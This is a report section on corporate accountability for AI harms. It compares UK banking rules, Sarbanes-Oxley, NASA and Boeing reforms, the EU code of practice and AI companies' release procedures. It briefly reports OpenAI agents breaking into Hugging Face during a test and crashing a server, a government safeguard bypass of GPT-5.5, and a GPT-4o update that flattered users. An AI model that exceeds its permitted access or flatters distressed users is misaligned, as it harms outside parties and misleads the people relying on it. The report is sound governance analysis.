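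The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as restitution and the surrender of profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both organizations, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each organization. Both figures are only illustrations, and the judge would have discretion over the amount.

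Other governments have also concentrated on the company's promises. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that the company should have known. This comes close to collective knowledge in practice, since what a few employees knew becomes evidence against the company. Iowa added a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They ask only for court orders and name no executives.

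### What paying for harm changes

Civil liability is a good way to decide who pays. A family can claim against a company without understanding its organization chart, and the company can usually pay more than any employee could. Liability can also make a company more careful, if it expects to pay for most of the harm it causes. Suppose a $5 million safety fix would prevent $20 million of harm. A company that would have to pay for all of that harm should make the fix. If only one victim in ten wins compensation, the company expects to pay $2 million, and skipping the fix is cheaper. The European rules on disclosure and presumptions matter because they should help more victims with good claims win.

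Even a company that pays full compensation decides for itself what to change. It could give its testers the power to block a launch, combine its safety tests or replace the head of product. It could also write a longer warning, or tighten the terms of use that its lawyers will cite in the next case. Either would cost much less and leave the model unchanged. If the compensation comes out of a central legal budget, the product division that insisted on the launch may lose nothing and keep the same growth target.

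Leaving the choice to the company often makes sense, because its managers know better than a judge which unit failed. But the managers who choose may include the ones who caused the problem. Court orders can limit their choices. For example, the order that British Columbia wants could require OpenAI to alert the police in defined circumstances, though the company might still decide which department judges whether a case meets them. A judge could also dictate the internal arrangements, but would need to know how the company works.

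Lawsuits can reveal who made the decisions behind a harmful AI model, since each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A settlement usually ends this process. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia before a trial could examine what the founders knew about the chatbot's effect on teenagers, so her family could receive compensation without the public learning who had made the decisions.

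## Does naming one accountable person work?

A company can name one person in advance to make or approve each important decision and answer for the result, so that nobody has to work out later who the decision-maker was. This fits the experiments on shared decisions, in which people did more when they thought a task was theirs alone. There is less evidence that naming one person works in large organizations, and most of that evidence comes from British banking.

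### Owners and charts

Apple made one version of the idea famous. Its staff call the owner of a task the directly responsible individual, or DRI. In a 2011 *Fortune* article, Adam Lashinsky described Apple meetings that produced a list of actions with a DRI's name beside each one. The DRI doesn't have to do all the work, but colleagues know whom to ask about it.

A responsibility chart applies the same idea to a whole project. Managers usually call it a RACI chart, after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people can do a task or advise on it, but the usual rule allows only one person to approve it. A chart for a new version of a chatbot might look like this:

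| Task | Does the work | Approves it and answers for it | Advises | Hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the new version | Post-training team | Head of research | Safety staff | Product staff |
| Test the finished version | Safety staff | Head of safety | Research and policy staff | Legal staff |
| Release it | Product staff | Head of product | Safety, policy and legal staff | Everyone else |

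Drawing up the chart forces managers to settle some arguments early. In a matrix organization, the heads of research and product might each assume that the other approves the final tests, or each claim the right to do so. The chart would also help outsiders. A regulator with OpenAI's chart for April 2025 could have quickly found out who approved the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

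But the chart doesn't show what happens if the head of safety thinks the finished version has failed its tests and the head of product still wants to release it. By then the safety staff can only advise. The chart also lists an owner but nobody who can question that owner, and accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone who can.

There is little evidence for either tool, and advice about them rests mostly on managers' experience. The closest research, on single code reviewers at Meta and safety leads in teams of AI agents, is encouraging but indirect. Bazigos and Harter linked clear roles to healthier companies, but that doesn't show that charts work, because a company can have clear roles without a chart and a chart can go unread.

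### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British regulators punished very few senior bankers after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, matrix structures and committee decisions had made it hard to pinpoint who was responsible for a breach. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had claimed ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions, and concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, repeated the line in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

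The regime began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most British financial firms. It is separate from the criminal-law rule on senior managers, despite the similar name. The PRA runs it jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

The main tool of the senior managers and certification regime for financial firms is a kind of responsibility chart with legal force. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map of how its management is organized. Regulators also list duties that a firm must assign to a senior manager, such as its approach to outsourcing or to whistleblowers. Keller and Kokkinis (2022), in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, describe these documents as a response to diffusion of responsibility and to how rarely senior people faced action.

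Every year, the firm itself must certify that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs if they could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Basic conduct rules cover almost everyone else. When senior or certified staff change employers, the new firm must get references covering the previous six years, so that people can't escape a bad record by changing jobs.

Naming a manager doesn't make them guilty of whatever goes wrong. Suppose a bank's mortgage advisers mislead customers. To punish a senior manager, a regulator has to show that the bank broke the rules, that the manager was responsible for mortgages at the time, and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Managers may delegate, but they must take reasonable steps when they do.

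The government had planned a harsher rule, a "presumption of responsibility", under which managers would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Before the regime started, the government put the burden of proof on the regulator instead, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' writing. That is fairer to managers, but regulators must now reconstruct what a manager knew and did, often years later.

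### What the regime has changed

The PRA's evaluation was favourable. In its survey, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70 per cent of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. But the PRA admitted that the answers should be treated cautiously because it regulates the firms it surveyed. Reid added in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of some 1,500 financial institutions.

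Surveys by other bodies give milder support. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019, but the board surveyed a wider range of staff over time and had no similar banks outside the regime for comparison. The trade association UK Finance questioned 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported more caution about risk, but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

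Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, while it oversaw about 7,850 senior roles. It thought the total for all staff modest. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the bonus rules predated the regime, and the PRA could not tell whether the regime had added anything. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior role, though firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

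Penalties have been rare. From March 2016 to September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to freedom of information data reported in Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) later requested figures for senior managers only. They showed that since 2022 the FCA had taken action in two cases, closed 28 without action and still had 23 open. It had opened 12 cases in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024.

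In one of the two best-known penalties, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. They were punishing something he did personally, so they hardly needed a statement of responsibilities to hold him accountable.

The other case looks more like a bad model release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the risks of relying on its main supplier for the move. The PRA didn't have to show that Abarca had written faulty code or meant any harm. But the law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB, had criticised the bank's board for not asking enough questions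 before the move. Abarca, the named owner, paid a fine and the directors did not, and it is debatable whether that matched their shares of the fault.

The small number of penalties could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators find it hard to use. The number of cases alone isn't enough to tell which. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, regulators favour the deterrence explanation. The firm also noted that six of the FCA's 23 most recently opened cases concerned only individuals.

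Independent researchers are more doubtful about the regime than the PRA, though they don't dismiss it. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, concluded that inconsistent messages and "irresolute application" were limiting what the regime could achieve. Keller and Kokkinis worried that enforcement would be too weak or too rigid, and that firms would treat good culture as a box-ticking exercise.

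*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports interviews with senior people in the industry about the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Several thought the regime had made decisions more conscientious. Others described a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers called in lawyers and avoided risks for fear of personal liability. The interviewees did not confirm reports that people were demanding "danger money" to take senior jobs. In the fuller study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025), interviewees seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but had mixed views about culture. They also thought that firms had worked hardest on the regime in 2016 and that regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere.

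None of this shows that the regime led to better decisions. The surveys and interviews record what insiders believe, and banks would probably have become more careful after a crisis anyway. There is stronger evidence that firms keep better records of who decided what, because even insiders who disagreed about culture agreed on this.

### Keeping the owners and cutting the paperwork

The British government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its plan, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), would take the certification of less senior staff and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities out of the law and leave the regulators to write simpler rules for both. For some senior jobs, firms would check candidates themselves and notify the regulators instead of waiting for approval, but people in those jobs would still be senior managers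 with the same duties.

The regulators have already eased some requirements under their existing powers. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) changed the rules on references, criminal record checks and responsibility maps, among others, with most changes applying from 24 April 2026. In October the regulators proposed further changes that would end formal certification for about 139,000 people and, by the FCA's estimate, save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The plans would also significantly reduce the number of jobs that need enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reported lawyers' warnings that allowing firms to vet more of their own managers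 could let in "bad apples".

The government's changes need an Act of Parliament. The bill likely to include them reached the House of Commons in September and was still there in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

Firms told the government that annual certification had become a formality, requiring thousands of assessments with little clear benefit. Firms benefit from less paperwork and the government wants faster growth, so the reforms aren't neutral evidence of what worked. Still, most respondents wanted to keep individual accountability at the top. Some warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave the remaining managers answerable for too much and some risks without an owner. An AI company copying the regime could reasonably start with a few accountable senior managers and leave out the annual certificates.

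### Executives who sign the accounts

Somewhat better evidence is available on a comparable American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed. The act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports personally. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

Just before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, ordered the heads of more than 900 of the largest companies to swear to their accounts, most of them by mid-August 2002. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no detectable reaction in share prices when executives signed. Beverly Hirtle, who studied only bank holding companies, found that their shares rose by roughly half a per cent on the day. Perhaps a signature reassures investors more when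 a firm's accounts are hard to understand, as a bank's are. But share prices reflect only investors' opinion of a signature, and an executive may become more careful without investors noticing, or sign without taking any more care.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined company accounts and found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies relied less on accounting choices to make their profits look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act changed auditing and much else at the same time, so the shift can't be attributed to executive certification alone. Still, the pattern is a warning for AI companies, because an owner who must sign for every major release has a reason to call the next one a minor update.

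A signature doesn't prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Certification showed whom to question about HealthSouth's accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false. The British test of reasonable steps doesn't require that proof, because a manager can fail it through carelessness.

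### Blame without control

A named owner can also take the blame for something they could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organizations behind it.

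One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it handed over control at the worst moment, so blaming only the pilots misses part of the cause.

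A later case only partly fits the pattern. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. But she had no control over Uber's decisions to switch off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving and to reduce the crew from two people to one.

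Experiments suggest that people blame humans who work with AI even when nothing else points to them. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The second member was either a human colleague or an AI system, and the story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale of 0 to 100.

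In all four studies, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the human was paired with an AI system. In the last one, readers gave an employee called Jo an average of 64 points when Jo worked with AI and 55 with a colleague. People who imagined themselves in Jo's position gave themselves 56 and 45. In another study, it made no difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or misfiled forms. Participants saw the AI system as less free to choose how it acted, and in the study that tested this explanation, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

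Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split would have been the sensible answer, but participants may have had good reason to answer differently, since nobody can hold a program accountable and an employee can perhaps overrule it. More worryingly, the scale had no place for the managers who had bought the AI system and designed the work. They could also escape notice in a real bank. The studies used imaginary loan cases and recorded opinions, so they don't show that anyone would punish Jo.

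Scapegoating may be deliberate. An executive who expects a launch to be controversial has a reason to appoint an "owner" a few levels down, because that person could take the blame. Players in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment had the same reason to delegate an unfair decision.

The usual reply is that ownership must come with authority, information and a budget. Nyilasy and colleagues likewise advise companies to record who can override an AI system and how staff should escalate a problem, so that responsibility matches control. The match can't be exact, because anyone in charge of a large project answers for some things they can't control, a gap that Simons thought useful for innovation. The reasonable-steps test is a good way to handle this gap, because the result depends on what the owner did with the power they had. This protects an owner with little power, but if the company has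 given the owner no power at all, they will pass the test and no one will be answerable for the harm.

### What the owner of a release would need

If an AI company names one owner for each model release, that person must be able to refuse or delay the release, and to withdraw the model afterwards. Naming an owner is in line with the European Union's code of practice for advanced models, which asks developers to allocate responsibility for serious risks. In the GPT-4o case, the owner would have needed the power to reject a version because testers thought it felt wrong, even though users liked it.

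The owner also needs to know what each department knows. An owner at OpenAI who had seen only the results of the user trial would have approved the release in good faith. The owner needs to see the testers' objections in their own words and the combined effect of all the changes, and needs the right to question any team directly.

An owner who knows what is missing also needs a budget to fix it. With staff and computing power, the owner could have ordered the missing sycophancy test and postponed the launch until the test was ready. Without those resources, the owner would have had to either approve a model that nobody had properly checked or block it on a hunch.

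Staff tend to treat whoever appraises them as their real boss, so it matters who sets the release owner's pay. If the head of product sets the owner's bonus and cares most about daily users, the owner has all the formal powers but a strong reason not to use them.

The chair of a release committee would usually fail these tests. A chair runs the meeting and may have only one vote, so the committee can approve a model that the chair opposes. Britain's regime counts the chairs of a bank's risk and audit committees as senior managers for their oversight role, but the executives still answer for the business. A chair could own a release if the chair made the decision and the other members only gave advice, but the company should then describe the arrangement as a single decision-maker with advisers.

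A policy lead without blocking power is an even worse choice. They may understand the risks better than anyone, but they can only object in writing, as Ravi Sinha did at Meta. If Meta had called him the owner of its chatbots' behaviour towards children, the title would have given him no more power over the product and made him the obvious person to blame.

Even a proper owner will have a boss who can overrule them. The company could record each time this happens and treat whoever overruled the owner as the new owner. If a chief executive orders a launch that the release owner has refused, the chief executive then answers for it. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, such a rule would have made it clear who had decided not to call the police, though it would not have improved OpenAI's threshold for calling them.

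The right person is hard to find. Someone who can stop a launch, question every department and pay for new tests will be very senior, possibly the only executive above both research and product, and probably has the most to gain from launching on time. Fear of personal liability might make them more careful, as some British bankers say it did, or might only make them keep better records. Extra caution at a bank may deny customers a useful product, but some is welcome when a product could harm millions of people. However, executives who are mainly protecting themselves tend to seek legal opinions, which won't reveal that a model flatters people in distress.

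## Do independent reviewers with power to block a release help?

The executive responsible for a release usually gains from launching on time. Many companies therefore add a reviewer who doesn't, and some let that reviewer stop the launch. After fatal accidents, NASA and Boeing tried to free their technical staff from their projects' control, and the large AI companies have copied parts of the idea. Later reviews suggest that this independence makes objections easier to raise and harder to hide, but there is much less evidence that it prevents accidents.

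### Advice, sign-off and blocking power

If a head of safety who thinks a new chatbot is dangerous can only advise, the head of product can read the warning and launch anyway. If the launch needs a sign-off from safety, a missing signature causes trouble, but the sign-off may only confirm that staff ran the tests, and a senior executive may be able to waive the requirement. With blocking power, the head of safety can stop the launch until someone above both of them, usually the chief executive, overrules the decision.

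A reviewer's independence is separate from the power to block a release, and it depends on who controls the reviewer's pay, budget and promotion. Reviewers whose bonuses come from the head of product will seldom block a release, even if they have the power to. A reviewer with a secure salary but no blocking power can object freely but can't stop the release.

Removing the product line's control over pay can also make reviewers too cautious. Suppose a reviewer gets a $10,000 bonus if the model launches, and expects to lose $50,000 in future earnings if it then harms someone. On average, the reviewer gains by approving the launch unless the chance of harm is above 20 per cent (10,000 ÷ 50,000), which is a very lax standard for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Without the bonus, any chance of harm is a reason to refuse, and a reviewer who thought only of their own career would block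 nearly every model. The best argument for letting a chief executive overrule the reviewer, provided the company records the decision, is that somebody has to weigh the benefits of launching.

### Safety staff at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the damage but could not get managers to obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, thought NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work, so safety staff depended on the managers they were meant to challenge. Those managers also controlled the schedule, the budget and exceptions to technical requirements. Safety staff said very little at the main meetings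 during the flight.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. The last power mattered because managers who can classify a warning as routine don't need to overrule it. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

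NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer in early 2005 and reworked it the following year, giving engineering managers at its field centres a larger role. Under the new arrangement, engineering, safety and medical specialists get their funding separately from the projects they check. If a project manager rejects their advice, they can appeal through their own chain of command as far as NASA's administrator.

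In 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group, which NASA had asked to check its response to the accident, accepted the plan for the new authority. But seven of its members added a separate statement criticising NASA's leadership and its lack of engineering rigour, and a new reporting line supplies neither leadership nor rigour.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed the launch because more foam might come off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery came back safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 5 per cent chance of disaster would also usually end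 well. But everyone knew who had decided and against whose advice, and Griffin had heard the objections, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries had stopped several levels below the administrator.

The shuttle's safety record after 2003 can't show whether the reform worked. Shuttles flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67 per cent (111/113 to the power of 22). NASA also redesigned the tank and started inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer run of safe flights would not have shown whether the new authority made a difference.

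### Engineers at Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Most Boeing engineers had reported mainly to the managers of their aircraft programmes, who had deadlines and budgets to meet. In September 2019 Boeing's board recommended that engineers report instead to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive, and the company adopted the change. Boeing also created a company-wide safety organization and a board committee on safety.

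In matrix terms, Boeing strengthened the specialist line at the expense of the product line. Its engineers kept working on the same aircraft, and the new reporting line did not in itself let any of them stop a delivery. The reform did more for the engineers' independence than for their power to block a delivery, whereas the Columbia board had wanted both.

The most useful later review came from an expert panel ordered by Congress, which reported in February 2024. Among other things, the panel examined a group of Boeing employees who approve work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator. Boeing had also reorganized this group's management, and the panel thought that this had reduced interference and retaliation. But it found that retaliation was still possible through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. The finding on salaries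 fits Stuckenbruck's observation that staff treat whoever appraises them as their real boss. The panel also found a gap between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing because factory workers had not refitted them after opening the panel. It blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. The accident is only weak evidence against the 2019 reform, because a design engineer's reporting line has little to do with factory work. But it illustrates that reviewers can stop only what comes up for review, since nobody had recorded the panel's removal.

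### The three lines model and the EU's code

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promotes the best-known general scheme for independent review, the three lines model. The first line is the managers who make the product and handle its risks. The second is specialists, such as compliance staff, who help and challenge those managers. The third is internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board.

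Banks had such a system before the financial crisis, and it did not protect them. The British parliamentary commission that criticised bankers for hiding behind collective decisions also thought that the three lines of defence had created a false sense of security, because risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. A company can therefore have all three lines on its organisation chart and still ignore its reviewers.

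The European Union adapted the scheme for AI in its code of practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Measure 8.1, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and a company can satisfy it by assigning four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Closest match in the three lines model |
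|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the risky business, such as the heads of research and product, and managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product | Second line |
| Assurance that the system is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |
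| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | The board |

The arrangement deliberately separates the people who answer for the danger from the executive who measures it. The heads of research and product can't hand the risk to a safety department, and the monitoring executive can't also be the person who wants to launch. Companies should also provide suitable staff, money, information and computing power, and set incentives that discourage excessive risk, which would give reviewers some of what they need. As examples of a healthy culture, the Commission lists letting staff challenge decisions and not punishing those who report risks to the authorities, including by demoting them or giving them a bad appraisal. These measures would address the salary problem at Boeing if companies took them seriously.

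However, Measure 8.1 does not give the monitoring executive power to stop a release. Under the wider code, a company should launch only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that companies set their own level of acceptable risk. They must set it in advance, which makes it harder to loosen just before a launch. A company could therefore follow Measure 8.1 fully and still let the head of product win every dispute that the rules don't settle.

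Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.1, and Meta refused to sign. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act, while Meta must show by other means that it complies. The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them, so it has had only four months to build a case. The code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

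OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the code. It gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that formally provides the models in Europe. It names no executive as the risk's owner or monitor, though it is a public summary and a fuller internal version may name both. The safety teams have reported since July to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. If she were the monitor, the arrangement would seem to fall short of Measure 8.1 because her role also covers research. The monitor might be someone else, such as the chief compliance officer.

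### Who can stop a release at the AI companies?

OpenAI still calls its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Under the framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model. The group can recommend a launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. OpenAI added that its leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

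The Safety Advisory Group therefore only advises the chief executive, who appoints its members. It may still be influential, since OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and give employees a summary if they ask, so there would be a record if the chief executive ignored its advice. But the group must also recommend measures that are as "non-disruptive as possible", which is odd for a group that may need to disrupt a launch.

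At OpenAI, the real power to block a release lies with the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company wrote in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee's powers became firmer that October, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a new kind of for-profit company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of that company. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

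The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or why. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. Without staff, the committee would have to rely on the company for most of what it knows about a model.

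The committee's independence from the company is also incomplete. The Foundation and the company have largely the same directors, so the same people must put the nonprofit's mission first in one role and may consider investors' returns in the other. Under the 2025 agreement, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, counts two such directors out of 11 and considers this the bare minimum. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests on safety questions, which partly answers the objection if they can keep to this rule.

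OpenAI has described its procedure in more detail than most of its rivals. Companies often revise these policies, so the comparison below uses the versions in force in 2025.

| Company | Who reviews or recommends | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | A committee can ask for reports and delay, halt or reverse a release |
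| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards, with comments from inside and outside | Chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" together | Sees the decision and the main report before the company goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who argue in writing that the model is safe enough | An internal governance body | Little detail |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Little detail |
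| xAI | Planned "risk owners" for each main danger | Little detail | Little detail |

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave one reviewer more formal power than OpenAI's gave its advisory group, because the responsible scaling officer made the decision jointly with the chief executive. But Anthropic had given that role in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. A head of science understands the models better than almost anyone and also has a large stake in releasing them. Under Measure 8.1, such a person could own the risk but not be the executive who monitors it. The chief executive and the scaling officer had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they decided. The Trust has no financial interest in the company and chooses some of its directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, adding regular public risk reports.

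Google DeepMind's policy alone doesn't make clear whether its governance body can block a release or consists of the executives who want the launch. Meta's leadership team seems to consist of those executives. In January 2024, Meta's child safety specialists objected to romantic AI characters, but the product's leaders prevailed by citing the chief executive. A procedure in which reviewers inform a leadership team would have produced the same result.

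Reviewers from outside the companies have more secure pay but usually even less power. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a way around its safeguards that worked on every kind of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had no power to delay the release until it had checked the fix.

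After testing another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR (2026) warned readers against treating its work as formal oversight. OpenAI's review for confidential information changed none of METR's conclusions, but the company could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions based on such information. In November OpenAI went further and let METR and three other organizations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and describes the assessors' job as evaluating the company's models and safeguards.

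### Harm before any release

Every procedure in the comparison mainly covers releases, but a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, which even an absolute veto over launches would not have covered. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not public whether anybody told the board committee.

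OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue the main type of training for their most advanced models. Its new monitoring also shows why a reviewer needs some say over budgets. The monitoring covers everything the most capable models write during training and uses about a fifth more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A reviewer who can demand that will often disagree with the research head who has to give up the computing power. Before the break-in, OpenAI had underestimated the model and was not monitoring it, so there was no such demand to refuse.

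The same reviewers may also need to consider several dangers together. OpenAI now divides the assessment of catastrophic risks among specialists in different subjects, and Constantin (2026) commented in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team had the whole picture any more. The specialists report to the head of safety, who could combine their assessments, but only with enough time.

### Would it have stopped the flattering model?

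OpenAI's release of a flattering GPT-4o in April 2025 is a good test of whether reviewers with power to block a release would help, because the company launched it even though some staff had doubts beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group probably would not have helped. The current version of OpenAI's framework, published on 15 April, nine days before the release began, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that agrees with a distressed person falls far below that threshold. The newer governance framework has a category for harmful manipulation, but it mostly covers areas such as influence operations and elections.

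The expert testers in OpenAI's Model Behavior group were the natural reviewers. If OpenAI had made their pay and budget independent but changed nothing else, they would have raised the same doubts and the company would still have overruled them. Nothing suggests that the testers had kept quiet for fear of their bosses.

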